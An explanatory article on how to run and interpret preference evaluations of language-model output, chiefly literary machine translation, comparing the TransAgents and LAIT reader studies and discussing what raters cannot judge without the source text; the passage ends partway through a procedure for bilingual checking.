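# Asking non-expert readers which of two texts is better: how to run and read preference evaluations of language-model output

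## What a preference evaluation is and what it can claim

In a preference evaluation, people read two texts written for the same purpose and choose the better one. The texts may be answers to the same question, stories on the same theme or translations of the same passage. Researchers and companies use these evaluations to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current machine translation, with one another or with human writers. Researchers have tested the method longest on translations.

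The people who choose between the texts, called raters, are often ordinary readers with no training in the task. When they judge translations, most of them cannot read the original. The evaluator usually also hides who or what wrote each text, which is called blinding. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters chose one system's text. It is harder to interpret than to produce.

### One trial, from the two texts to the win rate

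Take an invented case. A French novel contains the sentences "Il posa la lettre sur la table. Il n'avait pas dormi depuis l'avant-veille." A publisher has a human translation and wants to know how a model's version compares. The reader sees no French and no names, only this:

- A: He laid the letter down upon the table. Sleep had eluded him since the previous day.
- B: He put the letter on the table. He had not slept since the day before.

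A real trial would normally use more text than this. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, cut chapters of Chinese web novels into pieces of about 150 English words. They put the question "Which of the following writing style do you prefer?" above each pair, with a box for each text and a third for "No Preference".

The survey software shows the two versions in random order and records whether each came from the model or the human translator. If the reader ticks A, the evaluator counts a vote for the source of A. One vote is weak evidence, since another reader might have ticked B. Evaluators therefore show each pair to several people and use many passages.

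The evaluator must also decide how to count the votes. Wu and colleagues let the majority decide each passage and recorded an even split as no preference. Pooling all the votes instead can reverse the result. For example, if three passages have five readers each and the model's version gets three votes on the first, three on the second and none on the third, the model wins 67% of the passages by majority but only six of the fifteen pooled votes, or 40%.

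A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning text is. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) make this point about all relative judgements in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. If every reader finds one version slightly better than the other, it wins 100% of the votes, just as it would if the other were unreadable.

### Three things a win rate may measure

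Readers who enjoy a richer style will choose version A of the letter scene. A professional translator with the French at hand would probably choose B, because the original is plain and A's "upon" and "eluded" make it more ornate. Someone who checks only whether the English reports the same events will accept neither, because "l'avant-veille" means two days before and both translations make it one. The same pair gets three different answers, and only the readers' answer counts toward the win rate.

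People who quote a win rate may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Which text do these readers like?
2. Which text would experts call better?
3. Which text is faithful to its source or, where there is no source, correct?

The votes are direct evidence of what readers like, but only for these readers and this wording of the question. Wu and colleagues asked about writing style. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked which version of a novel's opening people would rather continue reading. A reader could admire the style of A and still prefer to continue reading B.

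The votes are evidence of quality as experts judge it only if readers and experts tend to choose alike on this kind of text. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a news item and a poem. The votes are even weaker evidence of faithfulness to the source. A reader without the source can catch an error that shows in the English, such as a character who dies and then speaks, but can't detect the missing day from A or B. Similarly, a chatbot answer that people like may not be true.

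Different questions about the same texts can produce different results in real data too. Läubli and colleagues had two groups of professionals compare English versions of Chinese news sentences, one by a professional translator and one by a 2018 machine translation system. Translators judged adequacy, or how much of the Chinese meaning each version kept. Excluding ties, they chose the human version in 86 of 189 cases, not a significant difference. English revisers judged fluency, or how well each version read as English, and chose the human version in 106 of 172 cases, a clear preference. Because the two groups had different raters as well as different questions, we can't attribute the gap to the wording alone. Still, anyone who ran only one of the comparisons would have reported either no significant difference or a preference for the human version, depending on which one they ran.

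A machine's text can be more accurate than a human's. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same systems and found machine translations ahead of the human reference (the human-made text that serves as the standard of comparison) on accuracy. The methods ranked the systems inconsistently, which the paper attributes to combining several qualities into one score, since such a score always favours some of them. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2016) had met the same difficulty in *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns*, where they say that which system is best depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign news story can put up with clumsy grammar that would be unacceptable to a student learning to translate.

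### Who the raters are

An expert rater is someone with training in the task, such as a professional translator for translations, a trained writer for fiction, or a clinician for medical answers. Everyone else is a non-expert rater, a group that includes crowd workers, general readers and avid readers. Crowd workers do small tasks for pay on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and may have no interest in the text. General readers come from the wider public, for instance through a survey company. Avid readers read a great deal of the kind of text in question; the fifteen whom Ferstler and colleagues hired reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year.

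A monolingual rater is anyone who judges a translation from the target language alone, whatever their skill. An English editor with thirty years' experience is a monolingual rater if they don't see the source text. Researchers disagree about whom to call an expert. Läubli and colleagues count machine-translation researchers as non-experts and note that earlier authors counted them as experts. When a study reports that "experts" preferred something, it helps to check what they were experts in.

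### Why evaluators ask ordinary readers

Cost is a large part of the reason for using non-experts. Wu and colleagues paid 30 US cents per judgement and needed only people who could read English. Professionals who know both languages are scarcer and more expensive, and marking every error in a whole chapter is slow. But non-experts are not always cheap. Ferstler and colleagues paid $110 per book, for about four hours' work, because they wanted people to read about thirty pages of each version.

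Choosing between two texts is also easier than scoring one. In *FiRE* (2026), annotators compared Chinese translations from six systems two at a time. The paper reports strong agreement among the annotators and attributes it to the simplicity of the task, at least when the criteria are explicit. Läubli and colleagues cite older evidence that raters agreed more, both with each other and with themselves, when they ranked translations than when they scored them. But an easier task does not guarantee agreement. After nearly a decade of ranking, Bojar and colleagues still listed low agreement among the method's unsolved problems.

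Wu and colleagues also argue that people who read a translated book do not need to know the original language, so they should be able to pick the better translation without looking at the original. This seems right as a case for measuring what readers like, which is what a publisher needs to know to choose the version that will please its customers. It is a much weaker case for measuring quality in general, because readers who cannot check a translation depend on the translator to be faithful. Someone who buys a Russian novel in English presumably wants that novel, not just a pleasant one. The argument fails altogether for contracts and medicine leaflets.

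### Scores and marked errors

The main alternatives to a preference are scalar rating and error marking. In scalar rating, the rater gives each text a number. Direct assessment, the best-known version, uses a scale from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) also used a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Scores can express the size of a difference, which a preference cannot, but two raters who think a text is equally good may give it different scores, such as 70 and 85.

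In error marking under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters judge a text one segment at a time. They highlight each error and give it a type, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and a severity. In the form that Freitag and colleagues use, a minor error adds 1 point and a major one 5, while a trivial slip of punctuation adds 0.1 and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, and the evaluator averages their totals, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible score. A rater of the letter scene would probably mark the lost day as a major accuracy error in both versions, and might add a minor style error for A's raised tone, which would give A 6 points and B 5. Unlike a tick in a box, the marked errors show why a text got its score, but the rater must know French and be trained to read it critically.

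### How translation evaluators came to preferences, left them and came back

Evaluators have distinguished at least two qualities of a translation since formal evaluation began. As Freitag and colleagues recount, the ALPAC report, a 1966 American review of machine translation, measured intelligibility and fidelity. In 1994, a programme of the US defence research agency ARPA measured adequacy, fluency and comprehension. When the annual machine-translation contest WMT began in 2006, its judges rated adequacy and fluency on five-point scales.

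According to Bojar and colleagues, who helped to run the contest, judges used the scales so differently that there was no clear way to combine their scores, and the judges also disliked the work. In 2007 the organisers introduced ranking, which was the official method from 2008 to 2016. A judge saw the source sentence, a human reference and the output of five systems, and ranked the five outputs, which yielded ten pairwise preferences. These judges had far more information than the reader of A and B, and most of them were researchers with systems in the contest. The organisers also tried Mechanical Turk, but gave it up because agreement was even lower and ensuring that workers did the task faithfully took too much effort.

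The rankings also favoured systems that happened to meet weak opponents. Ties at first counted in a system's favour, which rewarded systems that resembled others. From 2013 the organisers stopped publishing a strict order and instead grouped together the systems they could not tell apart.

In 2017 WMT moved to direct assessment. For translations into English, crowd workers scored each machine output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human reference, without seeing the source. This was cheap, but a correct translation could lose points for differing from the reference, and a poor reference could mislead all the raters. Freitag and colleagues later had professional translators re-evaluate entries from the 2020 contest using MQM. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries, but the professionals ranked both available human translations above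 every machine translation. Because both the raters and the method changed, the results don't show which caused the reversal.

Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, describes this succession of methods as a long struggle to get raters to agree. The latest change is a return to comparison. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, showed professional translators several Japanese versions of an English source at once. The translators marked errors as minor or major, without sorting them by type, and then scored each version from 0 to 100. With three versions on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gains to raters reading the source only once and to errors in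 one version helping them notice errors in the next.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 judged items from 48 systems in the resulting release. The change brings back the side-by-side view, but evaluators now also score the texts and mark errors. Meanwhile, simply choosing between two texts has become the usual method outside translation, above all for chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, members of the public vote between the answers of two models.

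Reference translations may also no longer be written by people. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) told entrants in its automatic-evaluation task that any references would be machine output, either edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. Before comparing a model with a "human translation", an evaluator should check how much of that translation a person wrote.

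## Two translation studies that reached different results

Wu and colleagues and Ferstler and colleagues both tested whether people who read novels in English like machine translations as much as human ones. Wu and colleagues' readers slightly preferred the machine translations. Two years later, Ferstler and colleagues' readers chose the human version about twice as often as the machine version when they compared passages side by side. The two studies differed at almost every step, from the choice of books to how readers recorded their answers.

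### TransAgents: web novels in short passages

Wu and colleagues' system, TransAgents, imitates a translation company. It runs many copies of one language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and instructs each to play a role such as senior editor, translator or proofreader. The copies acting as editors first compile a glossary, a summary of the book and notes on its tone, style and intended audience. Other copies then translate each chapter, adapt it for English-speaking readers and proofread it, while the editors review the drafts. Translation cost about $2 a chapter, and Wu and colleagues estimate that a professional would charge about $168.

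The test material came from the literary task at the 2023 WMT contest, which supplied twelve Chinese web novels (serial fiction published online) with English translations. Wu and colleagues took the first two chapters of each novel and compared TransAgents' translation with the contest's human reference and, separately, with a translation by GPT-4 Turbo alone. They divided the text at suitable points in the plot into 150-word segments, short enough to keep readers' attention. They do not state the number of segments, but the percentages they give for each genre fit a total of 263, or about eleven per chapter.

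Wu and colleagues first looked for readers on web-novel forums, such as those on Reddit, but responses came in slowly and some forums' rules forbade such requests. They then turned to the survey company SurveyMonkey, accepted only people in the United States and asked them beforehand whether they were interested in Chinese web novels. They admit that some people may have said yes just to qualify.

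Each person read all the segments of a chapter in their original order, since later segments can depend on earlier ones. The survey swapped the positions of the two versions at random and always put "No Preference" third. At least ten people judged each pair, and at least five remained after the team removed careless responses. A majority vote decided the result for each segment, and an even split counted as a tie.

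TransAgents won 52.1% of the segments against the human reference and 55.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. If there were 263 segments, it beat the reference on 137. The other 126 include ties as well as losses, so the reference won at most 47.9%.

The readers agreed with one another very little. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.17 in one comparison and 0.11 in the other. A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Many of the majorities were therefore probably narrow.

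Wu and colleagues call the readers' preference marginal in the body of their 2024 preprint, but not in its abstract. They also leave the word out of the abstract of the 2025 journal version, where they say simply that human evaluators preferred the system to the human references. Both versions show the same survey screen, with a question about writing style and three boxes.

The share of segments that TransAgents won varied widely by genre. The table gives this share for each genre, with the number of segments that best fits the published percentages.

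| Genre | Segments (inferred) | Against the human reference | Against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 31 | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| Fantasy romance | 9 | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Eastern fantasy | 22 | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Fantasy | 44 | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Sci-fi romance | 30 | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Contemporary romance | 56 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Horror and thriller | 25 | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Science fiction | 46 | 37.0% | 39.1% |

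Wu and colleagues suggest that TransAgents does well where a translator needs special knowledge, for instance of history or culture, and less well in contemporary settings. This doesn't fit well with its worst result, which was in science fiction, a genre with plenty of special vocabulary. TransAgents also lost to GPT-4 Turbo, the model it runs on, in the same three genres in which it lost to the human reference. A difference in style would explain the pattern at least as well, if readers enjoy ornate prose in fantasy but find it out of place in modern romance. And because the study spread twelve novels over eight genres, at least four genres had only one novel each, so a result for one of those genres may reflect only that book.

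TransAgents' translations are more ornate. The human reference has a man who "casually combed back his long red hair", while TransAgents has "his fiery red hair casually swept back". Its vocabulary was also more varied, scoring 119 on a standard measure of lexical diversity, compared with 89 for the reference and 95 for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking people which "writing style" they prefer draws their attention to this difference.

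The quality of the human reference is uncertain. Wu and colleagues could not confirm that its translators had worked without machine translation. The researchers also showed two professional translators the Chinese text of one randomly chosen chapter with all three English versions, unlabelled. Both thought TransAgents' version was the best written, though one noticed omissions and the other noticed many additions. One of them also said that the human reference seemed to rely on machine translation.

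### TransAgents' low BLEU score

TransAgents scored by far the lowest of the systems compared on BLEU, the usual automatic measure for translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. It calculates what proportion of the translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It then combines the four proportions into a score and lowers that score if the translation is shorter than the reference. A translation identical to the reference scores 100.

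Suppose version B of the letter scene, "He put the letter on the table", were the reference. Version A, "He laid the letter down upon the table", shares five of its eight words with the reference and two word pairs, "the letter" and "the table", but no sequence of three or more words. A's sentence would score at or near zero, although it means the same thing.

Wu and colleagues joined all the chapters into one document before computing the score, because literary translators don't always keep the original's sentence divisions. TransAgents scored 25.0, while the other six systems, including Google Translate, scored between 43.1 and 52.2. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 47.8, but with TransAgents' guidelines it scored 28.8 before adaptation and proofreading, so most of the drop happened at the first step.

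Wu and colleagues blame the measure, arguing that references offer only one way of wording a passage and that BLEU gives any other wording a lower score. To test this, they had a newer model, GPT-4o, translate a different set of Chinese texts, then reword its translations in entirely different vocabulary while keeping the meaning. The BLEU score fell from 29.4 to 11.5. The score from COMETKiwi, a model trained to predict a translation's quality from the source and translation alone, changed little, from 84.9 to 82.8.

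So rewording alone can cause a drop in BLEU as large as the one seen with TransAgents. But omissions also lower BLEU, and Wu and colleagues found that TransAgents had left out much of some passages. TransAgents also scored low in a small preliminary trial with MQM, the error-marking scheme. Wu and colleagues suspect that MQM does not suit literature. They may be right, but the test with reworded sentences does not rule out the simpler explanation that some of the lost points reflect real faults in the translations.

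### LAIT: the openings of published novels

Ferstler and colleagues wanted people to read translations as they would read a book. For their dataset, LAIT (Literary AI Translation), they chose fifteen acclaimed recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese, that professional literary translators had translated into English for publication. All but one of these translations came out in 2025 or 2026. The exception, Olga Tokarczuk's *The Empusium*, appeared in September 2024. The more recent a translation is, the less likely it is that a model was trained on it and could repeat parts of it.

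Two AI agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), produced the machine translations. Claude Code wrote guidelines based on the source text. Codex then translated one short passage at a time. Both agents checked each passage for faithfulness and literary quality, and passages that fell short were revised. A further round of checks covered the whole excerpt.

The team had picked this procedure from five candidates after six people, five of whom co-wrote the paper, read rival versions of sixteen other novels. It was the first choice for five of the novels, and the next most popular procedure was the first choice for four, so Ferstler and colleagues describe it as a good method but not clearly the best.

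They hired their fifteen readers through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and where possible gave them the kinds of story they liked. All the readers read mainly in English. At least three mentioned having edited AI-written or machine-translated books, so the group was less ordinary than "avid readers" might suggest.

Each reader took two novels, and each novel had two readers. The work on a novel had two parts:

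- **The whole excerpt.** The reader read about 8,000 words, or thirty pages, in one version, rated it and then did the same with the other version. One of the novel's two readers began with the human translation and the other with the machine's. Only after finishing both did they say which version they would rather continue reading, and whether it was slightly or clearly better. They could not declare a tie on this question, though they could on two others, about dialogue and word choice.
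- **The chunks.** At least a day later, the reader went through the same text again in chunks of about 300 words, with the two versions side by side. They highlighted good and poor wording, picked a version, explained the choice and said whether it had been difficult. Again there was no tie.

The fifteen excerpts, with two readers each, gave 30 comparisons. The 386 pairs of chunks gave 772.

Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 excerpt comparisons. This difference was not statistically significant, and with so few comparisons, an even split cannot be ruled out. Readers chose the human version in 522 of the 772 chunk comparisons (68%), which was statistically significant even after Ferstler and colleagues accounted for the same readers and books appearing many times. Readers also preferred the human version more strongly, calling it significantly better in 205 chunk comparisons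 and the machine version significantly better in 54.

Readers also favored the human translations when they rated each version on its own, before any comparison. On five-point scales, human translations scored significantly higher for acceptability as a published translation and for smoothness. They also scored higher for immersion and willingness to continue reading, but not significantly. A reader can prefer the human translation and still be quite content with the machine's, since 54% of machine versions received one of the top two ratings for willingness to continue, against 66% of human ones.

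### How much depended on the book

The source language made almost no difference to these results. Readers chose the machine translation in 32% of chunk choices for French, 34% for Japanese and 31% for Polish. The figure varied far more between individual novels, from 4% to 88%. The highest was for *Hooked*, by Asako Yuzuki, where both readers consistently preferred the machine translation. Ferstler and colleagues take this as a sign that a human translation may sometimes fall short.

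One of the two readers of *Hooked* thought the heroine seemed far too odd for a successful businesswoman and blamed a machine translator. The reader later learned that the character is a stalker on the edge of obsession and is meant to seem odd. This reader had also mistaken the human version for the machine's, so the human translator may have lost votes for conveying what the author wrote. A single comment can't establish that, but it shows how hard it is to judge a translated novel from its first thirty pages.

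The two readers of each novel preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only six of the fifteen novels, which is no better than chance. They agreed on 64% of the chunks.

Ferstler and colleagues also say on their project page that the human translations were fairly stable in quality over a novel, while the machine translations were better in some chunks than in others. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine-translated chunks and 12% of the human-translated ones. An evaluator who shows readers one short passage per novel could easily pick one that is better or worse than the rest of the translation.

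### What the readers liked and disliked

Of the 19 readers who preferred the human version of an excerpt, 15 gave smoothness as a reason and 8 said it was easier to understand. They often complained that the machine's sentences were choppy, overlong or in need of a second reading. For example, the machine translation of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye* included the phrase "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The reader understood what this was meant to say but found the human version far more natural. When readers preferred the human version of a chunk, their explanations mentioned a problem with the machine version 84% of the time.

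The eleven readers who preferred the machine's excerpts most often mentioned enjoyment, smoothness and immersion, each named by five of them. In the chunks, readers often preferred the machine's version for a particular choice of words. One reader liked "bento containers" better than "plastic containers" in a Japanese story. Another thought "spectacles" suited the period of *The Empusium* better than "glasses". In a fantasy novel from the *Witcher* series, a reader preferred the machine's "Do not take offence" to the human translator's "Don't be cross". These remarks fit the idea that TransAgents won in fantasy because fantasy readers enjoy slightly old-fashioned or elevated English.

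In a small side study, five more readers compared human and machine translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They chose the human version in 103 of 111 chunk comparisons. Four of the five were researchers or volunteers, so this is weak evidence about the size of the difference. It is still a good reason not to assume that a result for English holds for another language.

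### Automatic scores that favoured the machine

Ferstler and colleagues also scored the chunks automatically, and the machine translations averaged higher under every method. One method, LiTransProQA, has a language model answer a list of questions about a translation's quality. Its average score was 0.996 for the machine chunks and 0.920 for the human ones, where higher is better.

That result is partly circular, because the agents had used a modified version of the same list to decide which passages to revise. The other two methods, COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, were not used to produce the translations, and they also scored the machine higher. But the scores did not help to predict which version of a chunk readers would choose, because their correlation with readers' choices was weak or negative for every method.

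In the TransAgents study, the machine translation scored very poorly on BLEU, but readers slightly preferred it. In LAIT, the machine translations got better automatic scores than the human translations but fewer votes from readers. These results are compatible because BLEU measures how closely a text resembles the human reference, while the automatic methods applied to LAIT use no reference. But the automatic scores could not have replaced the readers' judgments in either study.

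### Why no single difference explains the conflict

The two studies differ in at least these respects:

| | Wu and colleagues | Ferstler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 12 Chinese web novels | 15 acclaimed French, Polish and Japanese novels |
| Human version | Contest reference; use of machine translation not ruled out | Published work of professional literary translators |
| Machine version | Agents running on GPT-4 Turbo | Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
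| Readers | US survey respondents, at least 5 per segment | 15 avid readers, 2 per novel |
| Text per choice | About 150 words | About 8,000 words, then about 300 |
| Question | Which writing style do you prefer? | Which would you rather continue reading? For chunks, which translation do you prefer? |
| Answers | Either version or no preference | Either version, with no tie |
| What counts as one result | The most popular answer for a segment | One reader's choice |
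| Machine's share of wins | 52% | 37% of excerpts, 32% of chunks |

The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest. TransAgents' lead over the human reference was slight, and the excerpt comparisons in LAIT are compatible with an even split. Only the chunk comparisons in LAIT show a clear preference, so only their result needs to be reconciled with the 52%.

The studies may have reached different results because their human translations differed in quality. A published literary translation has usually been edited, while one professional thought the web-novel reference was partly machine-made. A weak reference would have been easier for TransAgents to beat. But TransAgents did slightly better against GPT-4 Turbo than against the reference, so the survey respondents do not seem to have found the reference especially poor. Testing this explanation would require showing them a better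 human translation of the same chapters, which nobody did.

Progress in language models alone cannot explain the conflict. The models behind LAIT were about two years newer, which should have made the machine translations more popular. Some other factor must have outweighed that advantage and turned readers towards the human version.

The choice of books could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. By the inferred segment counts, TransAgents won 51 of 127 segments (40%) in contemporary romance, horror and science fiction combined, and 63% in the other five genres. A test set with more of the first three genres would have put the human reference ahead, even with the same readers, system and question. LAIT's results varied even more from book to book, and with only fifteen novels, a different selection could move the average noticeably.

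Short passages also seem likely to favour a machine translation with a vivid style, since a reader may enjoy 150 ornate words but tire of thirty pages of them. Within LAIT, however, readers favoured the human version about as often in 300-word chunks as in whole excerpts. This doesn't cleanly test the effect of length, because the readers had already read both versions in full before they saw the chunks. Readers who know that a translation becomes tiresome may judge each chunk of it more harshly.

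The "No Preference" option did not cause TransAgents' lead over the reference. Ties counted in the total but not as wins, so excluding them could only have raised the system's percentage. How people would have voted without the option is unknown. One study counted by segment and the other by individual choice, which may also have affected the totals.

The effects of the readers and the question are harder still to assess, because neither team varied them while keeping everything else the same. American survey respondents may have different tastes from people who read dozens of novels a year, or they may have read less carefully for 30 cents a judgement. Asking about style may favour the showier text, and asking which text someone would continue reading may favour the easier one. Comparing the two totals can't separate these possibilities, because the studies differed in so many ways at once.

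New comparisons that change fewer things could narrow the possibilities. For example, a study could show LAIT's chunks to survey respondents who have not read the full excerpts, keeping the question and answers the same. If the respondents also chose the human version about two-thirds of the time, neither the kind of reader nor the earlier thirty pages would seem to matter much. If they preferred the machine version, avid readers could then judge the same chunks without reading the excerpts first.

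## What readers cannot judge without the source text, and how to check it

None of the readers in these two studies saw the original novels, so they could not mark down a mistake that read well in English. Suppose a French novel contains the sentence "Elle faillit manquer le train de nuit, qui ne partait plus que le jeudi", and a reader must choose between two invented translations:

- C: She came within a little of missing the night train, which left no more but on Thursdays.
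- D: She missed the night train, which no longer ran on Thursdays.

C is clumsy but correctly says that the woman nearly misses the train, which by now runs only on Thursdays. D reads well but reverses both facts. Most readers would probably choose D. Under the MQM weights described earlier, a bilingual rater might give D 10 penalty points for two major accuracy errors and C 2 for two minor style errors.

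A reader who sees C and D together can tell that at least one of them is wrong about the train, but not which one. More text would help a little. If the woman wakes up in a sleeping car on the next page, the reader can spot D's first mistake, but will still miss the one about Thursdays unless the story mentions the timetable again.

### Which errors show in the translation

In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English source and then with it. The first six examples below come from their texts, and the last two are invented.

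| Kind of error | Example | Visible without the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated words | "Top Takeaway" stays in English | Yes |
| Inconsistent terms | The Great Wall gets three different Portuguese words, one of which means the wall of a room | Yes |
| Broken reference | Notre Dame gets a masculine pronoun, although "cathedral" is feminine in Portuguese | Yes, in context |
| Wrong sense of a word | A "guest" on a shopping site becomes a hotel guest | Usually |
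| Fluent mistranslation | A "steep" ridge becomes an "incredible" one | No |
| Omission | A sentence saying that bidders need an account disappears | No |
| Invented detail | "The letter" becomes "the crumpled letter" | No |
| Changed tone | Plain French becomes ornate English | No |

A translation can also be more definite than its source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A translator who settles the question adds information, and a reader who sees only the translation can't tell. A human reference doesn't solve the problem, because its translator may have settled the question too. Gain and colleagues conclude that checking whether a translation keeps the meaning requires the source.

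Readers can also object to something the translator got right, as they may have done with the odd heroine of *Hooked*.

Readers without the source text can miss even large omissions. In a passage printed by Wu and colleagues, a small boy asks a man with medical skills to save his parents. Before the boy gets his answer, another man picks him up, invites him to help fight the Mafia and asks him to be his son, while the adults trade insults. TransAgents cut everything between the boy's question and the answer. Its version has about 80 words, compared with about 320 in the human reference, but still reads like a complete scene. Wu and colleagues think that such cuts leave the plot intact but may weaken the characters.

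### Four translators, with and without the English

Picinini and Castilho nevertheless concluded that people can evaluate translations well without the source. Their four raters were in-house translators for eBay and native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. They read travel reviews and eBay help pages, always with the whole text in view, rated each sentence from 1 to 5, and marked errors using MQM. In one task they judged a single system on 41 sentences, and in another they compared Microsoft's translator with DeepL on 83. They first judged the Portuguese alone, then judged the same translations at least a week later with the English beside them.

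The comparison of the two systems came out almost the same both times:

| Average over four translators | Without the English | With the English |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rating | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepL, rating | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Microsoft, errors marked | 43 | 43 |
| DeepL, errors marked | 15 | 13 |

All four translators rated DeepL higher in both rounds. Picinini and Castilho also judged that a reader could detect 325 of 333 reported errors (98%) from the Portuguese alone. Six of the other eight were major errors.

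Raters sometimes miss errors that can be detected without the source text. In the single-system task, one translator marked 6 errors without the English and 17 with it. Picinini and Castilho classed only eight errors in the whole study as undetectable without the English, so this translator had presumably missed some detectable ones. Another translator's count for Microsoft fell from 29 to 13 with the English. The matching averages of 43 do not show changes like these.

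The raters also knew English. A translator who sees the Portuguese word for a hotel guest on a shopping site can guess that the English original used "guest" and see what went wrong. Someone who reads only Portuguese may be puzzled. These translators were also looking for errors, unlike a person choosing the more enjoyable of two stories.

The task was easy in other ways. Microsoft's translations had about three times as many errors as DeepL's, so even a crude method would have ranked the two systems correctly. Hidden errors matter more when two versions are close in quality. The texts were also short and practical, and an experienced eBay translator knows roughly what a help page should say, whereas nobody knows in advance what a character in an unfamiliar novel should say.

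Finally, the round without the English always came first. Picinini and Castilho sensibly chose this order so that raters would not remember the source, but raters could then carry errors from the first round into the second, which would make the two rounds agree more. Giving each condition to a separate group would avoid this.

The study is good evidence that trained bilinguals, reading in context, can rank two clearly unequal systems without looking at the source, but weak evidence that ordinary readers can do the same for two good translations of a novel.

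### Why the source used to matter less

Earlier researchers had also reported good results without the source. Picinini and Castilho describe 2014 work by Lane Schwartz on monolingual post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation without seeing the original. An expert in the subject confidently corrected 87% of the sentences, and a bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate, but about one sentence in six still lacked a correction that passed the check. In 2017, Yvette Graham and colleagues tested several ways for crowd workers to judge translations, with and without a human reference or surrounding sentences. They concluded that monolingual crowd workers could measure how well systems performed.

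In 2016, machine translations that read well were usually accurate. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, found that 434 of the 43,911 segments in that year's WMT contest, or about 1%, scored high for fluency but low for adequacy. When the clumsy translations are also the inaccurate ones, readers who choose the better English usually choose the more accurate translation too.

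Fluency is now a poorer guide to accuracy. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, professional translators scored English-to-Russian translations from 2024 out of 100. They gave the human version 81 for accuracy and 87 for fluency, and gave Claude 3.5's version 82 and 79. A reader who saw only the Russian would have good reason to choose the human version, even though it was rated slightly less accurate.

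In fiction, fluency and faithfulness may even conflict. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, studied 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The more a paragraph resembled prose originally written in the target language, the lower its faithfulness score tended to be. This held for human translators and Google Translate, but the link was weaker and often not significant for TranslateGemma, a language model. They measured both qualities automatically, using COMETKiwi for faithfulness. If COMETKiwi scores free but faithful translations too low, the results would exaggerate the conflict.

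### What untrained readers notice

Martindale and Carpuat also tested how ordinary readers respond to the two kinds of error. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages, one at a time. After reading each passage, people rated their trust in it and in the system, then saw a human translation and said whether their trust had changed. For the fourth passage, one group read a good translation, another read a clumsy one, and the rest read one that was fluent but misleading.

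The clumsy passage lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. People's trust in the misleading passage itself did not fall even after they had seen the correct human translation. However, Martindale and Carpuat used only one passage of each kind and did not check whether people understood the human translation, so some may have missed the contradiction.

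In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors helped an imaginary Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building. They saw four short messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors.

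In the Spanish text of one misleading example, the woman stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English begins "Write letters and signs". The correct picture shows characters spread across a floor, and the wrong one shows notes stuck to a wall.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning, and those with no Spanish did not reliably notice either. When a wrong translation pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often, but people were about as confident as with correct translations.

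Surprisingly, visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the clumsy English, though other English speakers had noticed it when Xiao and colleagues tested their materials. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and they were split among three kinds of error, so the study may have been too small to show what they noticed. The Spanish on the screen may also have led them to excuse odd wording.

Xiao and colleagues used language models to produce many of the translations but sometimes damaged the Spanish text first to cause errors, so their results don't show how often translations from current models mislead readers. Neither study asked readers to choose between two translations. Seeing two versions side by side might make clumsy English easier to notice, but it would not show readers which of two fluent versions had the right meaning.

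### Have bilinguals mark a sample

The most direct check is to have people who read both languages compare the translations with the source. A workable procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of passages before looking at the readers' votes.
2. Give two bilingual translators the source and both versions, without saying who or what produced them. Let them see the surrounding text.
3. Ask them to mark accuracy errors, including omissions and additions, and to rate each as minor or major.
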